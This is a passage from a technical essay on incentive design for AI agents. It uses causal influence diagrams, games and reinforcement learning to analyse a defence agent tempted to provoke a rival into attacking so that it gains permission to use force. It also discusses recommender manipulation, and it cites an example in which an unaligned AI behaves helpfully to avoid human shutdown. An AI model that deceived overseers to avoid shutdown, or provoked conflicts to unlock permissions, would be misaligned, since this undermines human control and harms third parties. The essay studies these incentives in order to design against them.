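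A defence agent should treat its rival the same way, using an opportunity that it did nothing to create. Under this method, a clumsy agent that provokes an attack by mistake still has its permission and will use it, whereas a forfeiture rule might have withdrawn it.

### Preferences that drift anyway

The second experiment used Krueger and colleagues' earlier simulation of content recommendation, which has ten types of user and ten types of article. A recommender shows articles to a sample of users and gets a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click come back more often, and by assumption every user becomes more interested in whatever topic the recommender shows them. The simulation trains 20 recommenders side by side, and every ten steps it replaces the worst with copies of the best. This selection favours recommenders whose users have become more predictable.

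Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as an ordinary variable, since a recommender may reasonably win loyalty by serving people well. They then made the score used for selection depend on imputed preferences. They tried all three ways of imputing them: users' initial preferences, the preferences they would have had after random recommendations, and a simple rule under which each user's favourite topic grows slightly more popular at every step.

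Over 100 runs, each version slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training. The version based on random recommendations did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy was about the same, loyalty changed as quickly, and training took less than 15% longer.

Users' preferences still drifted, however. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users grow fond of whatever they see. An accurate recommender causes more, because it keeps showing each user the same topic. The link between accuracy and drift is clearer in a rival method, which moved the recommenders to new groups of users at every step. This reduced drift at first by slowing learning, but it later made the recommenders more accurate, and preferences ended up drifting further.

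Removing an incentive to influence something is therefore safe only if the agent's ordinary behaviour does little harm to it. Farquhar and colleagues call a variable with this property *stable*. They compare a stable but easily manipulated variable to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut when used as a mallet.

### Ignoring the attack

Suppose the default action is keeping quiet and the designer trains the defence agent to ignore every effect of its conduct that runs through the attack. As before, the effort of goading subtracts 0.5 from the agent's utility, and the published analysis adds an unrelated benefit of 1. The training objective uses an attack probability of 0.1, the probability under the default action, whether the agent goads or keeps quiet.

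At $g$ = 8, keeping quiet then scores 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, and goading scores 0.6 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.1. The agent goads, and in the real world the rival attacks with probability 0.6. The attack is a side effect, since the agent would have goaded even if goading had made no difference to the rival. The agent therefore doesn't intend the attack in Ward and colleagues' sense, so a forfeiture rule that required a pretext would let it keep its permission.

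The result is worse at $g$ = 0. An ordinary agent keeps quiet, because goading is worth −0.7 to it and keeping quiet is worth −0.2. An agent that ignores the attack scores goading at 0.3 and keeping quiet at −0.2, so it goads and actually gets −0.7. The cut has removed a good incentive, since the damage path was the agent's only strong reason not to provoke anyone.

This agent makes the same choice as the one made indifferent to attacks by a charge, but it is better prepared for them. The indifferent agent made no backups, because the charge made up for any damage. An agent that ignores its own influence on the attack still expects one with probability 0.1. If backups lower its utility by 0.1 but reduce the damage from an attack by 2, their expected benefit is 0.2, so it makes them. However, it does nothing to prevent attacks. If repairing a weakness in the network would lower the probability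 of an attack from 0.1 to 0.02, the agent ignores that effect and will not give up any utility for the repair.

Whether it is safe to ignore the attack depends on the rival. A criminal group that scans the whole internet for victims may be nearly as likely to attack a quiet company as a provocative one. Attacks are then stable with respect to provocation, though perhaps not with respect to neglected repairs. But things a company does for good reasons, such as publishing research, winning customers or hiring a rival's staff, might prompt a resentful competitor to attack. Farquhar and colleagues think stability may be a reasonable assumption for systems that designers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward, and for those that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. A rival's temper isn't isolated, and it isn't clear that it withstands such pressures.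 One harmful example is enough to show that a variable is unstable, but they regard proving stability as an open problem.

Carey uses a separate concept, the *impact incentive*, for the influence that remains. It describes an agent's tendency to influence a variable, whether the influence helps the agent gain utility or is a side effect. An agent that ignores the attack but publishes its analysis has no instrumental control incentive on the attack, yet its optimal conduct raises the probability of an attack from 0.1 to 0.6. A designer who checked only for instrumental control incentives would miss this. Deleting the route from the attack to the objective doesn't prevent the impact, which needs only a route from the agent's conduct to the attack.

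The designer could penalise the agent for changing the probability of an attack. With a penalty of $k$ per unit increase, goading scores 1.1 − 0.5$k$, so any $k$ above 1 keeps the agent quiet. But a designer who wanted the agent to leave the rival's behaviour alone would penalise changes in either direction, and this would also punish the agent for repairing the network, which makes an attack less likely. The penalty should therefore apply only to increases. It is then a penalty for provoking attacks, and a designer who can set its size has less need of a method that avoids setting one.

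### Ignoring only the permission

It is better to cut only the permission path, because the damage path discourages the agent from provoking attacks. The agent's conduct still affects whether the rival attacks, and an attack still does damage, but the permission takes its imputed value. When the agent scores its conduct, it assumes it may use force only if the rival would have attacked even if the agent had stayed quiet.

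This calculation needs the three settings from the earlier analysis of intention, in which the rival attacks regardless (probability 0.1), only if goaded (0.5) or never (0.4). Keeping quiet still scores 0.6. If the agent goads, it may answer the attack in the first setting, which is worth 6. In the second it suffers an attack that it may not answer, which is worth −10. Including the unrelated benefit, the score for goading is

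$$0.1 \times 6 + 0.5 \times (-10) + 1 - 0.5 = -3.9$$

The agent keeps quiet. If the rival attacks anyway, the agent still disables the server, because the objective changes only how the agent chooses its conduct, not the actual permission.

The narrower cut doesn't require measuring $g$, the gain from force, whereas a penalty on the use of force had to match it. The imputed permission has probability 0.1 whether or not the agent goads, so a larger $g$ adds the same amount to both scores. Without the unrelated benefit, goading scores 5.5 less than keeping quiet at every value of $g$, the same margin as for an agent with no permission. The narrower cut therefore also removes the carelessness that a penalty on force left in place.

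It also has a reason to prevent attacks. At $g$ = 8, an ordinary agent would refuse to repair the weakness in its network even if the repair were free, because it would lose 0.08 × 6 = 0.48 from having 0.08 fewer attacks. For the agent that ignores only the permission path, the repair doesn't change the permission and avoids damage of 2 per attack prevented, so the agent will spend up to 0.08 × 2 = 0.16 on it.

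These results depend on the default action. Suppose the designer estimates the imputed permission from the records of an earlier agent that was already goading its rival. Goading is then effectively the default. The new agent assumes it will be allowed to answer any attack that goading provokes, so it expects damage of only 2 instead of 10. Without the unrelated benefit, keeping quiet scores 4.6 and goading 3.1. The agent still keeps quiet, but any unrelated benefit above 1.5 would make it goad.

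### What experiments cannot show

To compute the score of −3.9, the designer has to know whether a rival that attacks a goading agent would have attacked a quiet one too. The three settings assume that goading never prevents an attack that would otherwise have happened. This may be wrong, because a rival busy replying to public mockery might miss a badly protected machine that it would have found if the agent had stayed quiet.

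Suppose the two outcomes are independent. Without the unrelated benefit, goading then has these possible results:

| Rival would attack a quiet agent | Rival attacks the goading agent | Probability | Score, before effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.06 | 6 |
| No | Yes | 0.54 | −10 |
| Yes | No | 0.04 | 8 |
| No | No | 0.36 | 0 |

In the third row, the imputed permission lets the agent disable the server of a rival that has not attacked it. The objective counts this outcome, although it never happens in reality. With 0.5 subtracted for effort, goading scores −5.22, compared with −4.9 under the original assumption.

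No experiment can show which of the two figures is right. If the designer has the agent keep quiet on a thousand days and goad on a thousand others, there will be attacks on about 100 of the quiet days and 600 of the goading days, whichever figure is right. The figures depend on what would have happened on the same day if the agent had acted differently, and the designer can observe each day under only one kind of conduct.

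Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, prove when this difficulty arises. When the noise terms are independent, as they are in the models used here, experiments cannot determine a path-specific effect if and only if a kept path leads from the action to some later variable, and both a kept path and a removed path lead from that variable to the outcome. (Farquhar and colleagues restate the theorem with an extra "no", which reverses its meaning.) The attack is such a variable. Goading affects it along a kept arrow, and from it a kept path leads to the damage while the removed path leads to the permission and the use of force.

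Avin and colleagues call this variable a *recanting witness* because one part of the model uses the value it took when the agent goaded, while another uses the value it would have taken if the agent had kept quiet. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states the condition in terms of arrows, requiring each arrow leaving the action to carry only one value of the action. In the defence diagram, the arrow from conduct to attack has to carry "goad" for the damage and "quiet" for the permission, which breaks this condition.

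Their medical example involves AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS patients that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Antibiotics treat the pneumonia, and painkillers treat the headaches. Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Experiments can't answer this, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics. Experiments can answer the same question about painkillers. In this model, headaches affect survival only through the painkillers, so no variable lies on both a kept and a removed path.

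The proof relies mainly on two models, each with a two-valued action, a two-valued result and three equally likely noise settings. Switching the action changes the result in all three settings in the first model, but in only one setting in the second. Yet in both models, the result is 1 two-thirds of the time under one action and one-third of the time under the other, so no experiment can distinguish them.

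The theorem explains why the wider cut was easier. Making the agent ignore every effect through the attack removes only the arrow from conduct to attack, so no kept path reaches the attack. The designer then needs only the probability of an attack on a quiet agent, which can be measured. Avin and colleagues show more generally that any path-specific effect that experiments can determine is equivalent to one that removes only arrows leaving the action, but the cut that makes the defence agent safe here isn't of that kind.

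Statisticians still can't generally identify or estimate effects of this sort without stronger assumptions about how the data arose, as *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) notes. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) and *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) make progress on a different problem, estimating the effect of a treatment along a route that goes around the witness, which lets the witness keep a single value. The first sets out assumptions under which this is possible, including independence between variables in different hypothetical worlds. The second uses proxy variables to account for unmeasured causes. Neither approach would recover the effect along the permission path, because that path runs through the attack itself.

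### Working without the missing number

Farquhar and colleagues point out that a designer can compute path-specific effects in a simulation by assuming the independence that experiments can't test, and that weaker assumptions sometimes give bounds on these effects. A simulator can replay the same day with the same noise and a different action. But the result depends on how accurately the simulator models the rival, and two models of the rival that fit all the records equally well may give different scores.

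Bounds are more helpful in the running example. The probability $x$ that the rival would attack under both kinds of conduct must be between 0 and 0.1. Without the unrelated benefit, goading scores 8$x$ − 5.7, which lies between −5.7 and −4.9. For every $x$ in this range, the agent keeps quiet if the unrelated benefit is below 5.5 and goads if it is above 6.3. Not knowing $x$ therefore matters to the designer only when the benefit is between those two values.

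The range is much wider for a company that the rival often attacks anyway. If the probability of an attack is 0.5 when the agent keeps quiet and 0.6 when it goads the rival, $x$ can lie between 0.1 and 0.5. The unrelated benefit needed to make goading worthwhile is then between 1.5 and 4.7, depending on $x$, which nobody can measure.

A cruder imputation avoids the problem entirely. Before any attack the agent has no permission, so the designer can hold the permission at that value, just as the barging experiment held the person on the path. The agent chooses its conduct as if it would never be allowed to use force, and then uses force anyway if the rival attacks. The designer can measure every quantity this requires by staging attacks with the permission withheld. With the unrelated benefit of 1, the four objectives give these scores:

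| What the agent ignores | Quiet, $g$ = 8 | Goad, $g$ = 8 | Quiet, $g$ = 0 | Goad, $g$ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 4.1 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Every effect through the attack | 0.6 | 1.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Only the permission path | 0.6 | −3.9 | −0.2 | −4.7 |
| The permission itself, assumed never to come | −1.0 | −5.5 | −1.0 | −5.5 |

The last two designs differ in how much damage they expect from an unprovoked attack. An agent that assumes it will never have permission expects every attack to do 10 units of damage, although force would limit the damage to 2. It would spend up to 0.8 on the repair that was worth 0.16 to the agent above. It might also close a useful public service because the service attracts a few attacks that it could easily repel. For most companies this excess caution seems tolerable because it spares them from estimating something unobservable, but a hospital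 that has to keep its systems open to patients might disagree.

### When another variable takes over

All these scores depend on the agent's model of the world correctly separating the ignored variable from the others. Armstrong and Gorman (2021) argue in *Counterfactual control incentives* that a learning system often won't separate them correctly. They were criticising Carey and colleagues' version of the repaired recommender, but their objection also applies to path-specific objectives.

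One example is a mobile game whose algorithm chooses opponents for new players, with the objective of getting them to buy expensive weapons. New players know that a longsword and a flashy, costlier mace are equally good. But a player who loses to someone with the mace comes to overrate it and buys one. To stop this manipulation, the designers make the algorithm predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed.

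Watching an opponent fight with a mace also teaches the player how to use one. In the data, every player who has learned to use the mace also overrates it. The algorithm now has to predict what a player with the new skill but the old ranking would buy, and the data contain no such player. It may attribute purchases to the ranking, in which case the repair works. It may just as easily attribute them to the skill, in which case it predicts mace sales even with the ranking held fixed and goes on matching new players against opponents who carry maces.

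In the comments, one of the researchers who developed the control incentive agreed that an agent may still influence a variable as a side effect. They had added the word "instrumental" to the name to make this clear. Armstrong replied that the danger was greater, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. He seems right, because the recommenders in the drift experiment changed preferences by doing their job well, whereas the game's algorithm keeps using the manipulative strategy that the repair was supposed to end.

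The defence agent is especially prone to this error because permission to respond followed every attack in its records. An agent that learns from those records may attribute the gain of 8 to the attack instead of the permission. If it does, holding the permission at "no" doesn't change its predictions. With the unrelated benefit, it scores goading at 4.1 and keeping quiet at 0.6, the same as an agent that doesn't ignore the permission.

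The remedy is to supply the missing cases, for example by running simulated attacks in which the agent has no permission and bears the full loss of 10. This works here because the designer controls the permission, whereas nobody can directly reset a player's opinion of a mace. Another commenter suggested ignoring the second variable too, so that the game's algorithm would disregard both the ranking and the skill, but added that each additional variable ignored makes the agent worse at its task. For the defence agent, the obvious second variable is the attack, and if the agent ignores that too, it goads again at $g$ = 0.

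## A rival who anticipates how the agent will respond

So far the rival has attacked with a fixed probability, whatever the agent was allowed to do in return. An agent without a defence permission therefore suffered no more attacks than a quiet agent with one, and withholding the permission seemed to prevent provocation with little downside. A real rival would probably find out, or guess, whether the agent can hit back, and would attack more readily if it can't. To account for this, the diagram has to represent the rival as a decision-maker too.

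### Diagrams with several agents

Koller and Milch's *multi-agent influence diagram* assigns every decision node and every utility node to one of several agents. Each agent chooses a policy for its own decisions, and together these policies complete the model. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) calls the diagram a *causal game* if its arrows also represent causal influences.

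When there are several agents, the best policy for one usually depends on the policies of the others. An agent's policy is a *best response* if no other policy would give it higher expected utility, given the others' policies. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every agent's policy is a best response to the others' policies.

In the defence example, the attack becomes the rival's decision. An information link runs from the agent's conduct to this decision, since the rival sees whether the agent has goaded it. The rival also gets a utility node, with arrows from the agent's conduct, the attack and the use of force.

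### The defence example as a game

Suppose an attack is worth 4 to the rival if the agent doesn't respond and −3 if the agent disables the server. Not attacking is worth 0. Goading adds 5 to the value of attacking, perhaps because the rival's owners would enjoy the revenge or would lose face by doing nothing. The agent's payoffs are the same as before. With $g$ = 8, the agent gets 6 from an attack it answers with force, −10 from an unanswered attack and 0 from peace, and goading lowers its utility by 0.5.

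If the agent has the defence permission, the rival expects a payoff of −3 from attacking a quiet agent, so it stays away. Goading raises that payoff to −3 + 5 = 2, so a goaded rival attacks. The agent gets 0 from keeping quiet and 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 from goading, so it goads.

If the agent has no permission, an attack is worth 4 to the rival even when the agent has kept quiet, so the rival always attacks. The agent gets −10 if it keeps quiet and −10.5 if it provokes the rival, so it keeps quiet, but its network still suffers the full damage every time. With the fixed probabilities, a quiet agent without the permission got −1.0. The permission creates the incentive to provoke, but it is also the only thing that deters the rival from attacking a peaceful agent.

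The rival now never attacks a quiet agent and always attacks one that goads it, so goading raises the probability of an attack by 1 instead of 0.5. The earlier condition for goading still applies, but the threshold for $g$ falls from 3 to 2.5, which makes this predictable rival easier to exploit than the erratic one.

Even if the rival knows that the agent wants to be attacked, attacking is still worth 2 to it and holding back 0. It would hold back only if the goad added less than 3, or if the agent's force hurt it more.

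The game has a second Nash equilibrium, in which the agent keeps quiet and the rival's policy is never to attack, even when goaded. Goading this rival would bring the agent −0.5, so keeping quiet is its best response. The rival's policy is also a best response, but only because the agent never goads; if it did, the rival would prefer to attack. The usual way to exclude such equilibria is to require subgame perfect equilibrium, in which every policy is also optimal in the parts of the game that the players never reach. Hammond and colleagues extend this concept to multi-agent influence diagrams. All the results here use it, which amounts to solving the game backwards from the last decision.

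### How one policy shapes another

How the agent would respond to an attack clearly affects whether the rival attacks, but the ordinary diagram has no arrow for this deterrence. The agent uses force after the attack, so an arrow from force back to the attack would form a loop, which the diagram does not allow.

Hammond and colleagues solve this problem by adding a second layer to the diagram, making it a *mechanised graph*. Every variable gets one extra parent, its *mechanism*, which describes how the variable's value is determined. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy, and that of any other variable is its table of probabilities or pay-offs. Further arrows run from mechanisms to policies, showing what each agent takes into account when choosing its policy. The arrows between policies can form loops, because two policies can each be a best response to the other.

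A graphical test shows which of these arrows are needed. A mechanism matters to an agent's best response if it can change what the agent observes, or if it can still affect the utilities the decision influences once the agent's observations and decision are known. Hammond and colleagues prove that the test finds all the relevant mechanisms and no others.

In the defence example, the permission rule and the agent's rule for using force both meet the first condition for the rival's decision, because force affects the rival's utility. The missing route therefore runs from the permission to the rival's policy, then to the attack, and then to the damage. The permission makes attacks attractive to the agent along the permission path, but it also makes attacking a quiet agent unattractive to the rival along this new route.

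The second layer also distinguishes two kinds of change that look the same in an ordinary diagram. A *pre-policy* intervention happens before the agents choose their policies, so they can adapt to it, while a *post-policy* intervention happens afterwards. Hammond and colleagues illustrate the difference with Michael Spence's model of the job market. A worker, who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. Going lowers the worker's utility by 1 if they are hard-working and by 2 if they are lazy, while getting a job raises it by 5. The firm wants hard workers, but its hiring software receives information only about the worker's education. In one equilibrium nobody goes to university, and the firm may turn away anyone who does.

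Suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university. If the firm knows this, it can't infer temperament from a degree, so it hires everyone, and the worker's expected payoff is 5 − 0.75 = 4.25. If the firm doesn't know and keeps rejecting graduates, the worker's expected payoff is only 1.75.

### Secret permissions and bluffs

*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the method to cases where only some parties know of a change, by letting each agent respond only to the changes it can see. In its prisoner's dilemma example, each prisoner serves one year if both stay silent and two if both betray each other. If only one betrays, that prisoner goes free and the other serves five. The equilibrium is mutual betrayal, a total of four years. If the authorities then decide to free both prisoners if both stay silent, but tell only Alice, silence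 looks to her like a possible equilibrium. Bob, unaware of the offer, still betrays her. If she chooses at random between silence and betrayal, the expected total rises to four and a half years.

A defence permission can also be secret. A rival that wrongly believes the agent is defenceless attacks without being goaded. The agent then disables the server and gets 6, more than the 5.5 it would get by goading a rival that knew about the permission. An agent that gains from using force therefore has a reason to hide its permission and look weak. With $g$ = 0, the agent prefers a public permission, because that leads to peace, while a secret one leaves the agent with −2.

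The opposite case is a bluff, in which the rival believes that an agent without permission to strike back can do so. The rival then leaves a quiet agent alone, and the agent has no incentive to goad because it couldn't answer the attack. Keeping quiet gives the agent 0 and goading gives −10.5. No honest design in the example does better, but the bluff ends the first time a rival attacks anyway or reads the agent's specifications.

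Publishing the permission works as a *commitment*. In the simplest such games, a leader fixes its policy in public and a follower responds. Mishra and colleagues represent this by setting the leader's policy node to the chosen policy and letting the follower's policy adjust. In an example they take from Letchford and Conitzer, the leader gets a payoff of 2 in the only equilibrium of the original game. It gets 3 by committing to an action that would otherwise always be the worse choice, because the commitment changes what the follower does.

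Mishra and colleagues also show how to stop one policy from depending on another. A designer can dictate the dependent policy, which they consider against the spirit of the exercise, or change enough of the variables in between to break every route that makes the other policy relevant to it. In the defence example, concealing the agent's conduct from the rival would stop goading from working and leave deterrence intact. But conduct that provokes people is hard to conceal from them. The agent's rule for using force is much easier to conceal, but doing so would undermine deterrence instead of goading.

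### Which incentive results still hold

The theorems on incentives described earlier cover a single agent. They still apply if the rival's policy is fixed, because the rival's decision is then a chance node. With the policy "attack if and only if goaded" and $g$ = 8, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the attack. It gets 5.5 by goading, but would get −0.5 if it goaded and the rival did not attack, as with a quiet agent. It also has a small intervention incentive, because it would get 6 if it could make the rival attack without goading it. With $g$ = 0 the intervention incentive disappears, since the agent is already at peace.

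The theory's most useful result fails once the rival can adapt to the agent's policy. With a single agent, the absence of a path from its decision to a variable proves that it has no incentive to control that variable. The ordinary diagram has no path from the agent's response to the earlier attack. But if the agent can choose its rule for responding and make it public, a rule of striking back brings it 0 when it keeps quiet, while a rule of never striking back brings it −10. The agent therefore has an incentive to use the rule to control the attack, which a designer who checked only the ordinary diagram would miss.

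In a game, an agent can lose by gaining control of a variable if the others know about the control. A single agent never can, since it can always leave the variable as it was. Suppose a designer sets the penalty for using force too high, at 17. Striking back is then worth 6 − 17 = −11 to the agent, which is worse than the −10 it gets by submitting. If the agent can choose its response, it will submit. The rival knows this and attacks, so the agent gets −10. If a mechanism outside the agent's control strikes back automatically, the rival stays away and the agent gets 0, which is 10 more than when it can choose.

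The proof that a path makes an incentive possible works by making each variable on the path copy the one before. With several agents, this takes an extra step. One cannot simply assign the rival a function, so one has to find pay-offs that make copying a best response for the rival.

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, instead define incentives for games directly. An agent in a given equilibrium has an *influence incentive* on a variable if switching to some worse policy would change how the variable behaves, whichever best responses the other agents chose. The defence agent has this incentive on the attack both at $g$ = 8, where it goads, and at $g$ = 0, where it keeps quiet. Like the instrumental control incentive, the influence incentive doesn't show in which direction the agent influences the variable. Unlike that incentive, it also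 includes side effects.

### Removing the incentive without losing deterrence

A good design must now ensure that the agent prefers keeping quiet to goading the rival, and that the rival prefers leaving a quiet agent alone.

A perfectly enforced forfeiture rule passes both tests. If the agent stays quiet, it keeps its permission, so the rival stays away and the agent gets 0. If the agent goads, it loses the permission, so the rival expects 4 + 5 = 9 from attacking, and the agent gets −10.5.

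Cancelling the gain with a penalty of 8 on the use of force also passes. The agent still answers attacks, so the rival leaves it alone unless goaded, and goading gives the agent −2.5. Other penalties work too if they are above 5.5, which stops the agent from goading, and below 16, which leaves it willing to strike back. Within that range the rival's calculation doesn't change, because the penalty exists only in the agent's objective and the rival still loses its server when the agent strikes back.

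With fixed probabilities, an agent limited to cutting the rival's connection did exactly as well as one under the full charge. But a rival that anticipates this limit has less to fear, because it will keep its server. Suppose an attack that ends with a cut connection is still worth 1 to the rival. The rival then attacks a quiet agent, which gets −2 instead of the 0 it would get under the charge. The limit deters only rivals that would lose by attacking and having their connection cut, for example because the attack took a lot of effort to prepare.

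| Design, with $g$ = 8 unless removed | Rival's response to a quiet agent | Keep quiet | Goad | Optimal conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission | Attacks | −10 | −10.5 | Keep quiet |
| Permission | Stays away | 0 | 5.5 | Goad |
| Permission with perfect forfeiture | Stays away | 0 | −10.5 | Keep quiet |
| Permission with a charge of 8 on force | Stays away | 0 | −2.5 | Keep quiet |
| Permission only to cut the connection | Attacks | −2 | −2.5 | Keep quiet |

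An agent trained to ignore only the permission path also keeps quiet. It compares goading with a default of keeping quiet, under which no attack comes and no permission arises, so it scores goading at −10.5. The probability that the rival would attack whether or not the agent goaded it, which no experiment could measure, is now 0 because this rival never attacks a quiet agent. The rival responds to the permission the agent really has, not to the one assumed in training.

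Forfeiture now requires more reliable detection to deter goading. If an inquiry catches a provocation with probability $q$, goading is worth 5.5 − 16$q$, so $q$ has to exceed about 0.34, up from 0.26 with fixed probabilities. In the fixed case, a $q$ above 5/6 was enough whatever the agent's gain from force, $g$. Now no $q$ below 1 is enough for every $g$, because a quiet agent never gets to use force, and a large enough gain makes goading worthwhile even with a small chance of escaping detection.

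### A rival that fabricates provocation

The forfeiture rule also gives the rival a new incentive to fake evidence that the agent provoked it. If the inquiry accepts that evidence, the agent loses its permission to use force and the rival can attack without facing any. The rival might forge insulting messages or plant traces of an intrusion that appears to come from the agent's network.

Let $s$ be the probability that the fabrication succeeds. The rival gets 4 if it does and −3 if it doesn't, so attacking a quiet agent is worth

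$$4s - 3(1-s) = 7s - 3$$

to it. This is positive when $s$ is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Below that figure the rival stays away and the agent gets 0. Above it the rival attacks every time, and the quiet agent gets 6 − 16$s$, which is −2 at $s$ = 0.5. An innocent agent goes from complete safety to certain attack when the quality of the evidence falls only slightly.

The same threshold applies to honest mistakes. An inquiry that would wrongly blame a quiet agent 40% of the time does no harm in this game, because there is never an attack to investigate. At 45%, the rival can attack and rely on the inquiry's errors without forging anything.

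In general, if the rival gains $B$ from an unanswered attack and loses $L$ from an answered one, it has an incentive to fabricate when $s$ exceeds $L/(B+L)$. Valuable targets are therefore more exposed. If an unanswered attack were worth 9, a success rate above 1/4 would be enough. Harsher force raises the threshold, to 3/4 if the rival loses 12 from an answered attack. But it may also raise the agent's own gain, and it does more harm when the agent strikes the wrong party.

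Fabricating evidence helps the rival only if the agent's permission to use force depends on the verdict. A penalty for using force applies whoever started the fight, so forged evidence gains the rival nothing. It also gains nothing if an agent found to have provoked the attack keeps its permission and only receives a penalty in its objective. The agent then always responds to an attack with force, so attacking a quiet agent is worth −3 to the rival. Under the compromise, an agent found to have provoked the attack may still cut the rival's connection. Successful fabrication is then worth only 1 to the rival, which can expect to gain from attacking a quiet agent only if $s$ exceeds 3/4.

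Ward and colleagues (2022) define two incentives that help describe what the rival is doing. A player has an incentive to *signal* a variable to another player if it has an incentive to influence the other's decision and would lose that incentive if the other could observe the variable directly. This is an incentive to *deceive* if the other player also acts differently from how it would have acted after observing the variable. In their example, an AI system that may or may not share human values gains 10 if a human leaves it running and loses 10 if the human shuts it down. Both kinds of system behave helpfully, so the human learns nothing from their behaviour and leaves an unaligned system running that they would have shut down had they known it was unaligned.

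Suppose the inquiry is a player that wants a correct verdict and doesn't know whether this agent is the kind that goads. The forgery influences the verdict only because the inquiry can't see the agent's conduct. Ward and colleagues prove that nobody has an incentive to signal what the target already observes. A complete record of the agent's conduct that neither the agent nor the rival could alter would therefore remove the rival's reason to forge evidence.

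One of their theorems does not extend to this case. With two players, a player with an incentive to signal something has an incentive to deceive if and only if its policy is not truthful. But with three, an untruthful policy may deceive nobody, because the third player may reveal the truth. The defence agent is such a player. If it can always produce logs that expose the forgery, the inquiry decides as if it had seen the truth, despite the rival's dishonesty.

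### Third parties who provoke a conflict

Somebody outside the dispute may also want the two sides to fight. The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2012), in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, study an extremist who can do nothing but send a public message. Two players, A and B, each choose between aggression and peace without seeing the other's choice. A player who attacks a peaceful opponent gains $\mu$, and one who stays peaceful while the other attacks loses $d$. Aggression also has a cost $c$, different for each player and known only to that player. If the opponent is aggressive with probability $p$, aggression is better than peace by

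$$\mu - c + (d-\mu)p$$

When $d$ is larger than $\mu$, each side is more inclined to attack the more it fears being attacked. Economists call such actions *strategic complements*. When $d$ is smaller than $\mu$, each side backs down if it expects aggression, and the actions are *strategic substitutes*.

The extremist knows A's cost but not B's. A *provocateur* is an extremist who wants A to be aggressive and B to be peaceful, and everybody knows this. Baliga and Sjöström prove that with strategic complements there is an equilibrium in which both players still respond to what the provocateur says. The provocateur speaks up only when A is a "weak moderate", someone who would have kept the peace but will turn aggressive out of fear. B understands this, so it concludes that A is about to attack and turns aggressive unless its own cost is very high, which gives A good reason to be afraid.

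As an invented example, let $\mu = 2$ and $d = 6$, and let each player's cost be equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. Without a provocateur, players attack if their cost is below 3.33, so both keep the peace 44% of the time. With a provocateur, a provocation occurs whenever A's cost is between about 3.4 and 4.4. A then attacks, which rules out peace, and B attacks with probability 0.6. The overall probability of peace falls to 36%.

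Part of that fall occurs when the provocateur stays silent. Silence shows that A is not a weak moderate, which rules out some of the types who would have kept the peace. B then attacks 35% of the time, compared with 33% without a provocateur. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the dog that did not bark in the Sherlock Holmes story. They prove that every type of both players, even the most hawkish, is worse off with the provocateur than without, because everyone prefers a peaceful opponent.

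With strategic substitutes, the provocateur cannot succeed, because any message that made B more aggressive would make A back down, which is the opposite of what the provocateur wants. A pacifist extremist can succeed in that case by getting A to back down, though B becomes more aggressive.

Baliga and Sjöström also explain why the two players don't agree to ignore provocations. Each wants the other to be peaceful whatever it plans to do itself, so an appeal for calm isn't evidence of peaceful intentions. A leader who fails to react may also look weak and lose office. If the reward for reacting is large enough, the violent equilibrium is the only one. This seems a good reason not to reward a defence agent for looking tough. Provocation can still occur if sending the message has a downside for the provocateur, as an act of violence would, provided the downside isn't large enough to deter them.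 A second provocateur on the other side may make peace more or less likely, because that person's silence is also informative.

In a diagram, the provocateur is a third decision-maker whose message both players observe. No arrow leads from the message to either player's utility, so the message affects utility only by changing what the players infer about each other and how their policies respond. A two-party diagram that includes only the agent's own means of provocation omits this third party's influence.

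The defence example doesn't fit the model neatly. The agent answers an attack with force, but the rival attacks less readily when it expects force, so only one side escalates. A rumour that the agent is eager to fight would therefore tend to keep this rival away. Baliga and Sjöström show that their result survives a small probability that B reacts to aggression by backing down, but not a large one.

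An outsider could do more damage by impersonating the agent. Baliga and Sjöström note that provocateurs gain power when others can't tell their actions from those of a country's leaders. They cite Daniel Ellsberg's account of the American naval patrols that went back into the Tonkin Gulf in January 1965 to provoke an attack. The North Vietnamese probably couldn't tell whether the highest levels of the US government had approved the patrols. But after the 2008 attack on Mumbai, Indian officials clearly distinguished Pakistan's civilian government from its intelligence agency, which they held responsible.

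Suppose an outsider mocks the rival in the agent's name. The rival attacks, because attacking is worth 2 to it even if the agent responds with force. Under a forfeiture rule, an accurate inquiry finds that the agent provoked nobody, so the agent keeps its permission to use force. It disables the server and gets 6, compared with 0 from peace. The agent has done nothing wrong, but it has a reason to let the impostor carry on, and even to encourage one if the inquiry can't trace the connection. If the agent instead faces a charge of 8 for using force, it gets −2 from the same attack, so it would give up as much as 2 to expose the impostor before the rival reacts.

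## What trained agents learn when force is blocked until an attack

The calculations so far describe an agent that maximises its expected utility perfectly. A real agent's policy comes from training, often by *reinforcement learning*, in which an algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error to collect more reward. Whether such an agent learns to goad its rival depends on how the algorithm handles actions that the defence permission blocks.

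### The permission as a filter

A designer could implement the permission as a filter between the agent's policy and the outside world. The policy may choose force at any time, but the filter makes the agent hold back unless the rival has attacked.

The usual model of reinforcement learning, the *Markov decision process*, has no place for such a filter. It consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the agent always carries out the action its policy chooses. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, drop this assumption. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* adds a function $\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that the agent carries out action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. For the defence permission, this would be

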